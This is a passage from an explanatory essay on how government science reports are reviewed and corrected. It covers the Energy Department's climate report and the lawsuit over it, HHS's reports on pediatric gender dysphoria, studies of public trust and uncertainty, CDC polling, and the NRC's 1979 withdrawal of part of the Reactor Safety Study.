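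A tide gauge measures the sea relative to the land it stands on. If the land under a gauge sinks by 3 millimetres a year while the sea rises by 2, the gauge records a rise of 5 millimetres a year. If the sea's rise then speeds up to 4 millimetres a year, the gauge records 7. Steady sinking can therefore explain why the recorded rate is higher at one port than at another, but not why the rate at a port increases.

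Eight inches since 1900 is an average of about 1.6 millimetres a year. Satellites, which have measured the whole ocean since 1993, have recorded the rate rising from roughly 2 millimetres a year to more than 4. The report's claim was about the American coast, where winds and currents push the sea level up and down for years at a time and can hide a change in the trend. That is a reason to call the US record noisy, but not a good reason to reassure coastal towns when the global rise is accelerating.

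The report's chapter on extreme weather argued that most types show no long-term trend in the US, and that historical data do not support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense. McKitrick says he put 12 pages of extracts from IPCC reports into the chapter because they contradict alarming press coverage. This is probably the report's best-supported claim, since the IPCC itself has expressed low confidence in long-term trends for some of these events.

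The critics called the "no trends" message misleading. One problem is that rare events in one country provide too little data to detect trends reliably. If 17 hurricanes hit the US coast in an average decade, chance will often move the count by four in either direction. A real increase of 20% would add only three or four, so a researcher could easily miss it. As with fracking, finding no clear evidence in weak data does not show that there is nothing to find. The report's list also leaves out heatwaves and heavy rain, where scientists have found clearer trends.

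### Two outside reviews

More than 85 scientists organised their own review of the report and published it in early September 2025. At 459 pages, it was more than three times as long as the original. They said the report picked out favourable evidence, misquoted papers and dismissed most of the relevant research. *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) summarises their view that the evidence of danger has grown stronger in the 16 years since EPA's finding.

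These reviewers had volunteered for an effort to criticise the report, so a sceptical reader could fairly discount their overall verdict. Their specific corrections deserve more weight than the number of signatures, because anyone can look up a paper and see whether the report misquoted it.

In August 2025 the National Academies began a fast, self-funded study of the science on greenhouse gases since 2009. They published it on 17 September, after their usual pre-release review. The committee concluded that EPA's 2009 finding was accurate, had stood the test of time and was now supported by even stronger evidence. It assessed the same question as Wright's group rather than reviewing that group's report line by line.

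The whole study took about six weeks. The Climate Working Group spent about four months on its report, so lack of time is a poor explanation for the missing outside review. The authors may have expected little from the Academies. In one of the released emails, quoted by RealClimate, McKitrick imagined the Academies concluding that the report made some valid points but was "unfortunately biased and incomplete".

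### The authors' defence

Wright wrote that press coverage leaves many people with an exaggerated view of climate change, and that he chose the authors for their rigour and willingness to improve the debate. Curry believes that the IPCC and the National Climate Assessment, the US government's regular report on climate change, had ignored or barely addressed several important issues, including natural climate variability and the benefits of carbon dioxide for agriculture. She wrote that when members of the group commented on earlier assessments, the assessments' authors ignored the comments. She promised to treat public comments as a chance to learn rather than as attacks to repel.

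McKitrick argues that open comment is a tougher test than conventional review. He notes that the IPCC chooses its authors privately and forbids reviewers to share drafts, and that journals also keep manuscripts and reviews confidential. His group expected the department to publish the draft and all comments before the authors had answered any of them.

He is right about the IPCC's confidentiality, and the comments did bring in far more criticism than eight employees could supply. The 459-page review would probably not exist if the department had kept the draft private. But the IPCC eventually publishes the comments and replies, and its review editors oversee the authors. The Energy Department offered no individual replies, and nobody outside the group could require changes to its text, even to fix mistakes the public found.

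The complaint about excluded dissent is also only partly right. According to the department, Christy was a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 assessment and McKitrick had reviewed its last three. They had access to the mainstream process but, in Curry's view, little influence over it. To tell whether the IPCC's authors had closed minds or good reasons for rejecting their comments, an outsider would have to compare the comments with the replies. The IPCC has published both, but the Climate Working Group has not yet published a similar record.

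### What the judge decided

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025. They argued that the Federal Advisory Committee Act covered the group and that the department had ignored the act's rules on openness and balance. The government's main defence was an exemption for groups that meet only to exchange facts or information with an official.

Judge William Young rejected that defence on 17 September. He found that no reasonable jury could regard the report as merely a literature review, since it offered advice on "a renewed approach to climate policy", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. McKitrick still maintains that nobody asked the group for policy advice and that it gave none. But the group concluded that aggressive policies to cut emissions could do more harm than good, which most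 readers would take as advice.

In December the government stopped contesting the claims against the department. The judge ordered it to hand over the group's records and, in January, the names of the employees who had reviewed the draft. He entered his judgment on 30 January 2026.

| What the plaintiffs wanted | What the judge did |
|---|---|
| A declaration that the group was an advisory committee and that the department broke the law | Granted it, declaring the violations "established as a matter of law" |
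| The group's records | Ordered disclosure before the judgment, then declared that this had remedied the harm of withholding them |
| A ban on hosting the report on the department's website | Refused it |
| A ruling against EPA as well | Dismissed EPA from the case |

In the Environmental Defense Fund's *Plaintiffs’ Brief on Remedies with Respect to the Department of Energy* (2026), the plaintiffs also asked the judge to retroactively cancel the department's decisions to set up the group, send its report to EPA and publish it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* lists the relief he granted as a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' legal position. The report stayed online, and a department spokesman said the department was pleased that it could keep using the report.

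The judge dismissed EPA from the case because he saw "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the Energy Department and Wright had violated the act. The emails suggest that EPA was closely interested in the report's timing and branding. But the act regulates how an agency sets up and runs a committee, and Wright had done both. EPA had also argued that the plaintiffs could challenge its use of the report only in a different court, after the repeal was final.

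The judge did not decide whether the report was right, and a committee's compliance with the act does not determine whether its science is correct. But if the department had followed the act, experts who disagreed with the five authors could have joined the group or spoken at its meetings, and the authors would have heard the objections while they could still change the text quietly.

### EPA's final rule and the promised revision

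EPA repealed the endangerment finding in early 2026. According to McKitrick, the agency stated in a footnote to the final rule that it did not rely on the report. He says EPA instead cited recent court decisions limiting what agencies can regulate without clear instructions from Congress, and concluded that it lacked authority over greenhouse gases and so should not issue findings on climate science. McKitrick has an interest in keeping the report separate from the repeal, but the footnote is also awkward for him because some people took it to mean that the administration had abandoned his work. He disputes this, saying that EPA neither accepted nor rejected the report.

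The report therefore helped justify the proposal but, by his account, not the final decision. Judges reviewing the repeal will probably focus on EPA's legal authority, so they may never evaluate the report's science. Corrections also came too late to affect the proposal. EPA had already repealed the finding by the time SciTechDaily covered the reply by Santer and colleagues in May 2026.

McKitrick says the authors have been working through the criticism individually but cannot publish a revised report because of court-imposed conditions. No such order appears in the case summaries by the Climate Litigation Database and the Clearinghouse, and Wright had disbanded the group before the judge's first ruling. Still, the department would risk breaking the law again if it reconvened the same five people without following the act.

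In November 2026, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University who worked on the 459-page review, wrote that one of the report's authors had told him a revised version exists. *The Fix is Still In* (Dessler, 2026) explains what the authors would have to do for other scientists to take it seriously. At a journal, authors must answer every point the reviewers raise, mark each change in the text, and persuade an editor, who can reject the paper. Authors who judge their own replies will be tempted to accept the easy comments and dismiss the painful ones. Dessler expects the group to do this, but he calls the original report "fossil-fuel propaganda" and is not a neutral judge of whatever they publish.

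His procedure is sensible anyway, and the authors could follow most of it without his approval. They could publish a table listing each substantive comment, their answer and any change they made. Readers could then check, for example, whether the authors had added the upper stratosphere to their discussion of temperatures. Finding an editor both sides would accept is harder, and the IPCC's glacier error shows that an editor is useful only if they insist on a proper answer.

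### The dismissed authors of the National Climate Assessment

Congress requires the government to produce a National Climate Assessment at least every four years. In April 2025, while Wright's group was drafting its report, the administration dismissed about 400 scientists who were working on the sixth edition. Within days, the American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society invited them and other researchers to submit work to a joint collection in the societies' journals. The societies said the collection would not replace the assessment.

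According to the plaintiffs' brief, Curry told Politico in December 2025 that officials had asked the Climate Working Group to write the next assessment. By September 2026 the government was planning to amend the fifth edition, published in 2023. Experts interviewed for Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026) doubted that the amendment was necessary or objective, and questioned whether the process would meet the rules for highly influential scientific assessments.

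The scientists who turned to journals gained independent editors and review before release, which Wright's authors never had, but they lost the official standing of a government report and the staff who would have combined hundreds of studies into one account. A county engineer sizing a storm drain could once look up the region's expected rainfall in the assessment. Now the engineer may have to find the relevant papers, compare their methods and decide which to trust.

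## Peer review after publication: two US health department reports

The climate authors have not yet published a revised report, but the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has revised one that it released before review. HHS published the report, on treating gender dysphoria in minors, in May 2025. It then sought outside reviewers and published a second edition with their reviews that November. In August 2026 it released a survey on a related subject without any peer review.

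Gender dysphoria is distress people feel when their sense of their gender conflicts with their sex. Doctors may offer adolescents drugs that suppress puberty, then testosterone or oestrogen, and in some cases surgery. The major US medical associations support offering these treatments, while health authorities in Sweden, Finland and the UK have restricted them.

### The first edition and its unnamed authors

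President Trump ordered the report on 28 January 2025, in an executive order titled "Protecting Children From Chemical and Surgical Mutilation", and gave HHS 90 days. The order also directed federally funded insurance programmes to stop covering the treatments and barred hospitals that take federal money from providing them, according to City Journal's *A Long Overdue Return to Reality in Pediatric Gender Medicine*, which welcomed the report. The president therefore chose the policy before HHS reviewed the evidence.

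HHS's *Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025) came out on 1 May, three days after the deadline, and ran to more than 400 pages. Its core is a review of earlier systematic reviews. The authors screened 3,484 articles, found 17 suitable reviews and rated the certainty of the evidence for benefits as very low. This means the true effects could differ a lot from those in the studies, not that researchers have shown the treatments to fail. They also called the evidence on harms "sparse", but argued from physiology that some harms are certain and others plausible. They concluded that doctors should not offer the treatments to minors, and favoured psychotherapy, although they found little evidence that it relieves gender dysphoria either.

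HHS did not name the authors. Its press release said withholding the names would protect the integrity of the coming peer review, according to NPR's *Health care for transgender children questioned in 400-page Trump administration report* (2025). The next day a spokesman added that HHS wanted to shield the authors from intimidation. He said they held a broad range of political views but did not answer questions about how many there were or where they worked.

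The American Academy of Pediatrics objected within hours. Its president, Susan Kressly, said that HHS had not consulted the academy, had misdescribed its recommendations and had relied on "a narrow set of data". Other critics objected to the report's support for "exploratory" psychotherapy, which they feared could include attempts to change a young person's gender identity, known as conversion therapy (Dawson, 2025, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Report on Pediatric Gender Dysphoria*, written for the health policy group KFF). The HHS report rejected that comparison.

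On the day of publication, before peer review, the White House adviser Stephen Miller called the treatments "barbaric", and the head of a Christian legal group said the report should lead to the closure of every gender clinic in America. The biggest policy use came after the second edition, in August 2026, when the administration announced that it would stop paying for the treatments in minors through Medicaid and CHIP, the public insurance programmes for people on low incomes and for children. It based the decision on the HHS report, according to NPR's *What's behind HHS claims that gender-affirming care 'may' radicalize* (2026). Doctors who oppose the cut say that most accepted medical recommendations also rest on evidence that would count as low quality.

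The deadline doesn't explain why HHS released the report as a finding. HHS could have published an open draft on the same day without needing a deferral under the Peer Review Bulletin.

### Who reviewed the report

Yuan Zhang, one of the report's authors, told The New York Sun (*Final Trump Administration Report Sharply Questions Benefits of Medical Gender Care*) that the team had suggested reviewers to HHS, including some it expected to be critical, and that most declined. HHS also invited three medical bodies that support the treatments. The American Psychiatric Association agreed, and the Endocrine Society, which represents hormone specialists, refused. The pediatrics academy drafted a review but withdrew shortly before publication, one of the report's authors said.

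Wright, in *Eager to Affirm, Yet Unwilling to Defend Their Claims*, called the two refusals an "astonishing dereliction of responsibility". By refusing, the societies gave up a chance to put specific errors on the record. But the government was already using the document, and the societies did not know who had written it, so they had reason to doubt that their comments would matter.

HHS's *Supplement to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025) contains seven reviews in full, with the authors' replies. Only the psychiatric association rejected the report's claims. The other six reviews, by seven individual specialists, were largely favourable but raised objections.

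| Reviewer | Main objections or requests | The authors' response |
|---|---|---|
| American Psychiatric Association | Unclear methods, unnamed authors, no scrutiny of the harm of withholding treatment; listed 16 publications to consider | Pointed to a 174-page appendix on methods; had already covered 12 of the 16; added a discussion of one new report |
| Trudy Bekkering and Patrik Vankrunkelsven, Belgian specialists in evidence-based medicine | No statement of conflicts of interest; no plan registered in advance | Added disclosures; said there had been no time to register a plan |
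| Richard Santen, a former president of the Endocrine Society | Should discuss whether the treatments are experimental; gave wrong hormone ranges | Declined the discussion as too complex; found and corrected a mislabelled range |
| Lane Strathearn, paediatrician | Long-term harms are uncertain too; history chapter rests partly on "conjecture and hearsay" | Added sentences on uncertainty; defended the chapter |
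| Jilles Smids, Dutch medical ethicist | One chapter too accusatory; unsure that clinical trials would be unethical | Defended both passages |
| Johan Bester, medical ethicist | Should call for more research on psychotherapy and say more about consent | Agreed on research; declined to expand on consent |
| Karleen Gribble, nursing researcher | Should cover loss of breastfeeding and the effects of breast binding | Added both |

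The authors had a stronger case than the psychiatric association on methods. The association had complained that they did not explain how they chose studies, but Bekkering and Vankrunkelsven found the search terms, the selection rules and the list of excluded reviews. The two reviewers used a standard checklist and had "no major remarks" on the design or conclusions. They reviewed only the 20-page chapter on systematic reviews and its appendix, so their approval does not extend to the chapters on ethics, history or the conduct of clinics.

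Some reviewers who liked the report agreed with the association about anonymity. Bester wanted to know who had written it and what conflicts of interest they had, and the Belgian reviewers called the missing disclosures the most important problem. The authors replied that hiding names is an established way to keep reviewers focused on content. Some journals do this, but their editors know the names and can check for conflicts. HHS had also asked the public to rely on the report while the names were still hidden.

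The review was not fully anonymous either. Smids disclosed that he had commented on an early version of the ethics chapter and later on several other chapters, and that he already knew who some of the authors were. He had also co-written an article with Moti Gorin, one of the nine authors. The Bulletin calls for reviewers who took no part in the draft. Smids was candid and raised real objections, but HHS should not have counted him as an independent reviewer.

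The second edition named the nine authors, and five of them disclosed payments for legal consulting, expert testimony or speaking on the subject. The Sun described all nine as at least sceptical of the treatments, though their politics leaned left on average. Several said that HHS had promised them independence and kept its word, and the philosopher Alex Byrne said he would have resigned otherwise. They declined to say who had picked the team or how.

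The authors also answered two hostile journal articles that HHS had not commissioned. Gender clinicians and researchers wrote them, including some whose studies the report criticised. One article accused the report of "numerous violations of scientific norms". Readers can therefore compare the strongest criticism with the defence, even though the critics had stayed outside the formal review.

### What changed, and what HHS called it

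HHS started correcting the report before any of the reviews arrived. *Errata to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025) lists the changes it made by 15 May, two weeks after publication. The report had used "irreversible" in place of "reversible", swapped British and Finnish treatment recommendations, and criticised the American Psychiatric Association for the American Psychological Association's policy. A careful reader could have caught these errors with a few more days before publication.

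After the review, the authors replaced some depression scores taken from an uncorrected version of a study. In response to Strathearn, they added to the foreword that there had been "inadequate research into the frequency and severity" of the harms. They also added a table of suicide rates at four clinics, a section on conflicts of interest among the writers of other guidelines, and a caution that psychotherapy's effects on gender dysphoria are uncertain. The main conclusions stayed the same. HHS kept the May edition online in a file labelled "pre-peer-review", so anyone can compare the two editions.

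On 19 November, HHS (2025) announced the new edition under the headline "HHS Releases Peer-Reviewed Report Discrediting Pediatric Sex-Rejecting Procedures". In the release, HHS named the two societies that had declined to take part, but not the psychiatric association, which had taken part and rejected the report's claims. HHS also did not mention that it had already published the report in May. As part of the announcement, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the treatments "malpractice", although the authors maintain that they made no policy recommendations.

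The report was "peer-reviewed" in the sense that outside specialists had examined it and its authors had replied. But many readers take the phrase to mean that an independent editor was satisfied with the replies, and no editor was involved. The label also lets HHS claim the budget office's presumption of objectivity if anyone requests a correction.

### The survey of August 2026

HHS commissioned the second report, *Where the Clinic Meets the Movement*, from researchers at Rutgers University, the Network Contagion Research Institute and the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Fedida, Finkelstein and colleagues asked whether people who support medical guidance on affirming transgender identity also tend towards "left-wing authoritarianism". By this they meant hostility to perceived oppressors and enthusiasm for censorship and for overturning traditional institutions. One of the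 five authors, Colin Wright, had criticised the two societies for refusing to review the 2025 report.

They recruited 1,305 adults through an online survey platform and excluded 97, mostly for failing quality checks or not finishing the survey, which left 1,208. Respondents rated five statements drawn from medical guidance, such as "People should be supported in expressing their transgender identity", and 13 statements about authoritarian attitudes. They also judged whether six acts were justified, including killing Donald Trump, burning immigration enforcement buildings and violence against the police.

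People who agreed more with the medical guidance were somewhat more likely to justify each act, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.35, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Authoritarian attitudes correlated more strongly with justifying the acts, at 0.47 to 0.54. The authors suggested that gender ideology "may function as an ideological accelerant" for people with authoritarian leanings.

The researchers had publicly registered their plan before collecting data. Registration makes it harder to switch outcomes, but it cannot show whether the questions measure what the researchers say they measure.

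HHS (2026) acknowledged two limits when it announced the survey on 26 August. The survey can't show whether the beliefs cause authoritarian attitudes, the attitudes cause the beliefs, or something else causes both. It also measured whether people called violence justified, not whether they had committed or planned any. The headline stated more bluntly that people who hold these beliefs "Are More Likely to Justify Political Violence". HHS's *New Research on Gender Ideology and Left-Wing Authoritarianism* (2026), the survey's web page, presents it as a department report and does not mention peer review.

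Liliana Mason, a political psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that she would have recommended rejecting the paper. She objected that the authoritarianism scale mostly measures closeness to the Democratic Party, and that 55% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 27% for Republicans. She also said the paper left out how common support for violence is among strong partisans on both sides. Alexander Tsai, a psychiatry professor at Harvard, said the data did not support the "accelerant" claim. Some experts who spoke to News From The States called the questions biased and poorly crafted.

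The lopsided sample would ruin an estimate of how many Americans justify violence, but it matters less here because the authors were looking for links between attitudes. Mason's point about partisans is stronger. None of the six acts targets a left-wing politician or cause, so the survey gave people on the right little opportunity to justify violence against their opponents. The department's term "radical gender ideology" also poorly describes the medical guidance scale, where the average answer was 4.87 out of 7, or mild agreement.

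A reviewer would probably have asked for one more calculation too. When the authors predicted views on violence, they tested each scale alongside political identity but never both scales together. On a combined score for violence, the guidance scale had a correlation of 0.36 and the authoritarianism scale 0.60. The guidance scale also accounted for 31.5% of the variation in authoritarianism, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.56. The usual formula for holding authoritarianism constant then gives

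(0.36 − 0.56 × 0.60) ÷ √((1 − 0.56²) × (1 − 0.60²)) ≈ 0.04

This estimate is rough because the published figures come from different statistical methods. If it is close, then among equally authoritarian people, support for the medical guidance barely predicts whether they justify violence. The authors' theory could still hold, since they think the beliefs give authoritarian people a target, but the department's headline would be much harder to defend.

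Wright told NPR that the authors would submit the paper to a journal and that the lack of review so far "does not make it pseudoscience". He is right, but his reply does not explain why a government department published the paper as its own report before releasing the data. One author said the data would come "soon". Kristopher Kaliebe, one of the 2025 report's nine authors, objected that NPR had not told readers about that report's later peer review. But even he, in *NPR's Double Standard on Politicized Science*, answered "Fair enough" to the complaint about the paper's missing review and data.

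### Telling a real review from a formal one

Readers can check whether a post-release review was more than a formality by asking who chose the reviewers, whether their reports are public, and whether the review could have changed the conclusion.

| Question | 2025 report on treatment | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers? | HHS, with suggestions from the authors; most of those invited declined | Nobody so far; a journal's editors would choose them |
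| Can the public read the reviews? | Yes, with the replies and both editions | There are none, and the data were not public in early October 2026 |
| Could the conclusion have changed? | The rating of the evidence could have; the advice against treatment probably could not | A journal could reject the paper, but HHS would not have to withdraw its version |

The 2025 report does best on openness, because HHS published even the harshest reviews. It does worse on the choice of reviewers, though partly because some critics chose not to take part. More critics might have taken part if HHS had asked a body such as the National Academies to choose the reviewers.

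It is harder to judge whether a conclusion could have changed, because the second edition would look much like the first whether the report was sound or its authors were stubborn. The authors had published their method for rating the evidence, so the Belgian reviewers had a real chance to find a missing study or a misapplied rule. They found neither, and systematic reviews commissioned for Britain's health service had reached a similar result.

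Smids praised the ethics chapter, which he had helped with, but doubted that the authors could rule out a benefit for a small group of adolescents. They replied that no such group had been shown to benefit, and kept their view that even clinical trials were in tension with research ethics. No editor or arbiter had the power to make them reconsider. The president's order against the treatments would have stood even if all seven reviews had rejected the chapter.

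The survey could still get a real review if the authors submit it to a journal and publish their data. They also plan an experiment to test whether reading the medical guidance changes people's attitudes. If a journal rejects the survey or the experiment finds no effect, HHS will have to decide whether to announce that outcome as prominently as it announced the original result.

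## How disputes affect trust in official science

The rule for releasing a finding early accounts for lost credibility, but the examples used invented figures for that loss. A real figure is hard to find, partly because "trust" can mean several things.

An agency deserves trust if its findings usually turn out to be right and outsiders can check how it reached them. Pollsters measure whether the public trusts it, which is a separate question. Specialists and courts show their trust by using its findings, for example by designing a bridge around its flood estimates or deciding a case on its evidence.

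Public trust in an agency can differ from the reliability of its work. Suppose a state flood agency gets 95 of every 100 warnings right. If the governor accuses its staff of bias, its poll ratings might halve, even though its warnings are as good as before and engineers still use them. An agency can also win more public trust than its data justify, as EPA probably did for a while with its first statement on fracking. The judge in the fluoride case paused a lawsuit to wait for a final review instead of using a draft, a distinction few members of the public would notice.

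### What experiments on readers have found

A warning that a finding has not been peer reviewed works only if readers understand what that means. *Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) tested this in five studies in Germany and the United States. Without an explanation of peer review, non-scientists found preprints as credible as peer-reviewed articles. When given a short explanation, they rated preprints as less credible.

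The word "preprint" can mislead readers. *Public understanding of preprints* reports that some people, when asked to define the word, thought it meant that other scientists had already checked the work. One respondent trusted such research more because "it has gone through multiple sets of eyes". An agency would do better to write "no outside specialist has checked this" than to use "preprint" or EPA's notice that it has not "formally disseminated" a draft.

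Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), in *Credibility of preprints*, surveyed 3,759 researchers about how they judge unreviewed papers. Respondents rated open data and independent checks of the claims as highly important, and other scientists' opinions of the paper as less important. People don't always judge papers the way they say they do, but the answers suggest that an agency could keep researchers' trust during a dispute by publishing its data.

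Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce people's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. They added uncertainty to news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration, either as a numerical range or in words. Ranges reduced trust only slightly, and words reduced it more. People's existing views affected whether they believed the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

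A larger experiment with COVID-19 statistics gave a similar result. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found among 10,519 people that giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source. This is good news for agencies, which need people to trust their future statistics too.

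Earlier American studies of environmental risks were less encouraging. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, giving a range made the government look honest and competent to 25–49% of participants, depending on the study, and dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%. So an agency that gives a range will lose the trust of some people but probably gain the trust of more.

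In all these experiments the uncertainty came from a single source, and nobody disputed the number. Open disagreement among experts seems to do more harm. Gustafson and Rice reviewed the experiments on uncertainty in 2020 and found that error ranges mostly had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement commonly had negative ones. *Scientist trust in medical research*, a survey of authors in 28 countries, cites evidence that people who distrust health advice also tend to think that scientists disagree and keep changing their minds. This is only a correlation, and distrust could make people notice disagreements more.

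If this is right, agencies face an awkward choice between openness and public trust. The National Toxicology Program published harsh reviews with its phone study, which made the agency easier to check and so more deserving of trust, but may have lost it some public trust.

There is less evidence on whether correcting your own mistakes helps. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, in *Disclose your flaws!* (2016), had people judge a science blogger whose post contained a flaw. Readers thought less of the blogger's expertise once they knew about the flaw, but they judged the blogger more honest and well-meaning when the blogger had pointed it out than when another scientist had. A government department differs from a blogger because many people already have an opinion of it and its critics will repeat the mistake for years. Experiments like these also measure opinions minutes after people read one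 text, so they cannot show whether lost trust returns by the following month.

### Polls on US health agencies

Polls spanning years show a steep fall in public ratings. In September 2026, only 26% of about 600 American adults polled by Gallup rated the CDC's work excellent or good, the lowest share on record (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*). The Food and Drug Administration got 25%, also a record low.

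Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026) reports a poll of 2,205 adults on whether they trusted the CDC's health recommendations. The health research group KFF asked whether people trusted the CDC for accurate information on vaccines, according to TechTarget's *47% of patients trust CDC, down from start of RFK Jr. tenure*.

| Pollster and question on the CDC | Dates compared | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
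|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: excellent or good work | 2024 and September 2026 | 40% to 26% | 65% to 20% | 19% to 32% |
| Harvard: trust its recommendations | Spring 2025 and spring 2026 | 77% to 50% | 92% to 34% | 63% to 67% |
| KFF: trust its vaccine information | September 2023 and early 2026 | 63% to 47% | 88% to 55% | 40% to 43% |

Much of this is partisan. Republicans' ratings of the CDC in the Gallup poll fell from 70% to 16% between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, and Democrats' ratings fell after President Trump returned to office and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. took over the health department. Democrats rated the agency 46 points higher than Republicans did in 2024 and 12 points lower in 2026.

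But party loyalty can't explain all of the decline. In the Harvard poll, trust also fell among independents, from 77% to 47%, and it rose only 4 points among Republicans while falling 58 among Democrats. SSRS's *RFK Jr. vowed to restore public trust in health* reports that Kennedy has defended some of his more controversial decisions as necessary to restore trust, but so far he has lost many more people than he has won over.

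In the same poll, trust in the CDC fell by 27 points, while trust in state and local health departments, which Kennedy does not run, fell by 14 and 12 points. As a rough estimate, if a general loss of trust in public health accounts for 12 to 14 of the CDC's lost points, the other 13 to 15 probably reflect views of the CDC itself. The part specific to the CDC could be larger, because people who lost trust in the CDC may have lost trust in their local health department as a result.

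None of the pollsters asked whether the agencies' reports had passed peer review. The closest question was in the Harvard poll, where 60% of adults said they worried that federal health agencies made too many decisions without following standard processes, according to HealthDay's news story *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026). Respondents may have been thinking of unreviewed reports, but it is at least as likely that they were thinking of the replacement of the CDC's entire vaccine advisory committee.

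Poll results also depend on the wording of the question. Between 2021 and 2024, about 40% of respondents in Gallup's polls thought the CDC was doing good work, while around 75% in Harvard's trusted its recommendations. Many Americans apparently believed the CDC's advice even though they thought poorly of the agency. For an official deciding whether to publish a warning early, it matters more whether people will follow the next warning than whether they like the agency.

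### How the Reactor Safety Study came about

In 1979 a US agency took the rare step of publicly withdrawing its endorsement of part of its own scientific assessment, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). The study estimated how likely nuclear power plant accidents were and how many people they would kill.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the study in 1972. In 1957 it had published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in the 1960s, which the commission withheld for years, raised that figure to perhaps 45,000. The commission believed that such accidents were extremely unlikely but could not show how unlikely.

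Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that officials hoped a new study would "bury" the old estimates. Wellock is the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in January 1975. James Ramey, one of the atomic energy commissioners, saw the study's value for public relations and added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser, was more nervous and wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

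The commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct about 60 people. They had no meltdowns of large commercial reactors to count, so they broke each possible accident into smaller failures that engineers had seen before. An "event tree" starts from one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows everything that could happen next. A "fault tree" starts from a bad outcome, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to its possible causes.

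Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and two emergency pumps each fail one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, and the reactor will lose its cooling once in 10 million years. But if a single cause, such as a fire, also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the accident becomes about 11 times more likely. The estimated risk depends heavily on these shared causes, and engineers had little data on them.

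### The draft, the final report and its summary

The team's draft, published in August 1974, estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, much higher than the one in a million that officials had expected. With 100 reactors, that would mean one meltdown about every 170 years. Small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had worried about. But the team expected most meltdowns to do much less harm than the earlier studies had suggested.

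Reviewers sent more than 1,800 pages of comments. The Atomic Energy Commission's own regulatory staff were broadly favourable (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). They agreed that the risk was very low and thought that the draft overstated the chance of a meltdown. They also found its treatment of earthquakes "too shallow to justify the conclusions reached", and complained that the draft gave a margin of error for its final results without showing how the team had calculated it.

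In March 1975, while the team was revising the draft, a shared-cause failure occurred at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, and workers improvised to shut the reactor down safely.

In October 1975 the NRC released the final *Reactor Safety Study*, with a short executive summary for the public. The study compares the risks from 100 nuclear plants with those from fires, plane crashes, dam failures and meteors. The summary listed an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident as one in 5 billion per year, compared with one in 4,000 for road accidents and one in 2 million for lightning. It also described non-nuclear accidents as about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The press release repeated these figures, and the NRC's chairman called the report "soundly based and impressive".

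The comparison had two weaknesses. Deaths from cars and lightning come from official records, while the reactor figure came from a long chain of calculations about an accident that had never happened. The headline numbers also counted only people who would die soon after an accident. A footnote stated this, and the text discussed later cancers separately, predicting they would be too few to detect among normal cases. But a reader who looked only at the graphs would have missed the cancers.

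### The Lewis review and the withdrawal

Critics complained about the summary for nearly two years. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing the NRC, also expressed misgivings. The NRC then set up a review group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study, among them a Princeton physicist and an engineer from the electricity industry's research institute.

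Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) spent about a year reviewing the Reactor Safety Study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, they called the study's fault and event trees a sound method and the best available tool for the job, but they could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the margins of error were much too narrow, but could not say by how much.

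Some of the calculations were poor. To estimate how badly the Browns Ferry fire might have gone, the team had treated the failure of four valves as a random event that could have happened at any time, when in fact the valves had run out of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

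The group was harder on the summary, which it found described the report poorly and in a "soothing tone". Reviewers of the draft had suggested labelling the deaths in its graphs as "early fatalities", but the team had not responded. One reviewer told the group that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final version.

The group also blamed the review process. The full report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, so specialists struggled to follow a calculation from one volume to another. They had little time to review it, and many of their comments were lost among hundreds of pages from people with no technical knowledge. According to Lewis and colleagues, some NRC staff had developed a "siege mentality" and could no longer tell good criticism from bad.

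The NRC accepted the findings on 18 January 1979. The statement enclosed with the letter from its chairman, Hendrie (1979), "withdraws any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary". The commissioners no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, and they called its peer review inadequate. They also told their staff to

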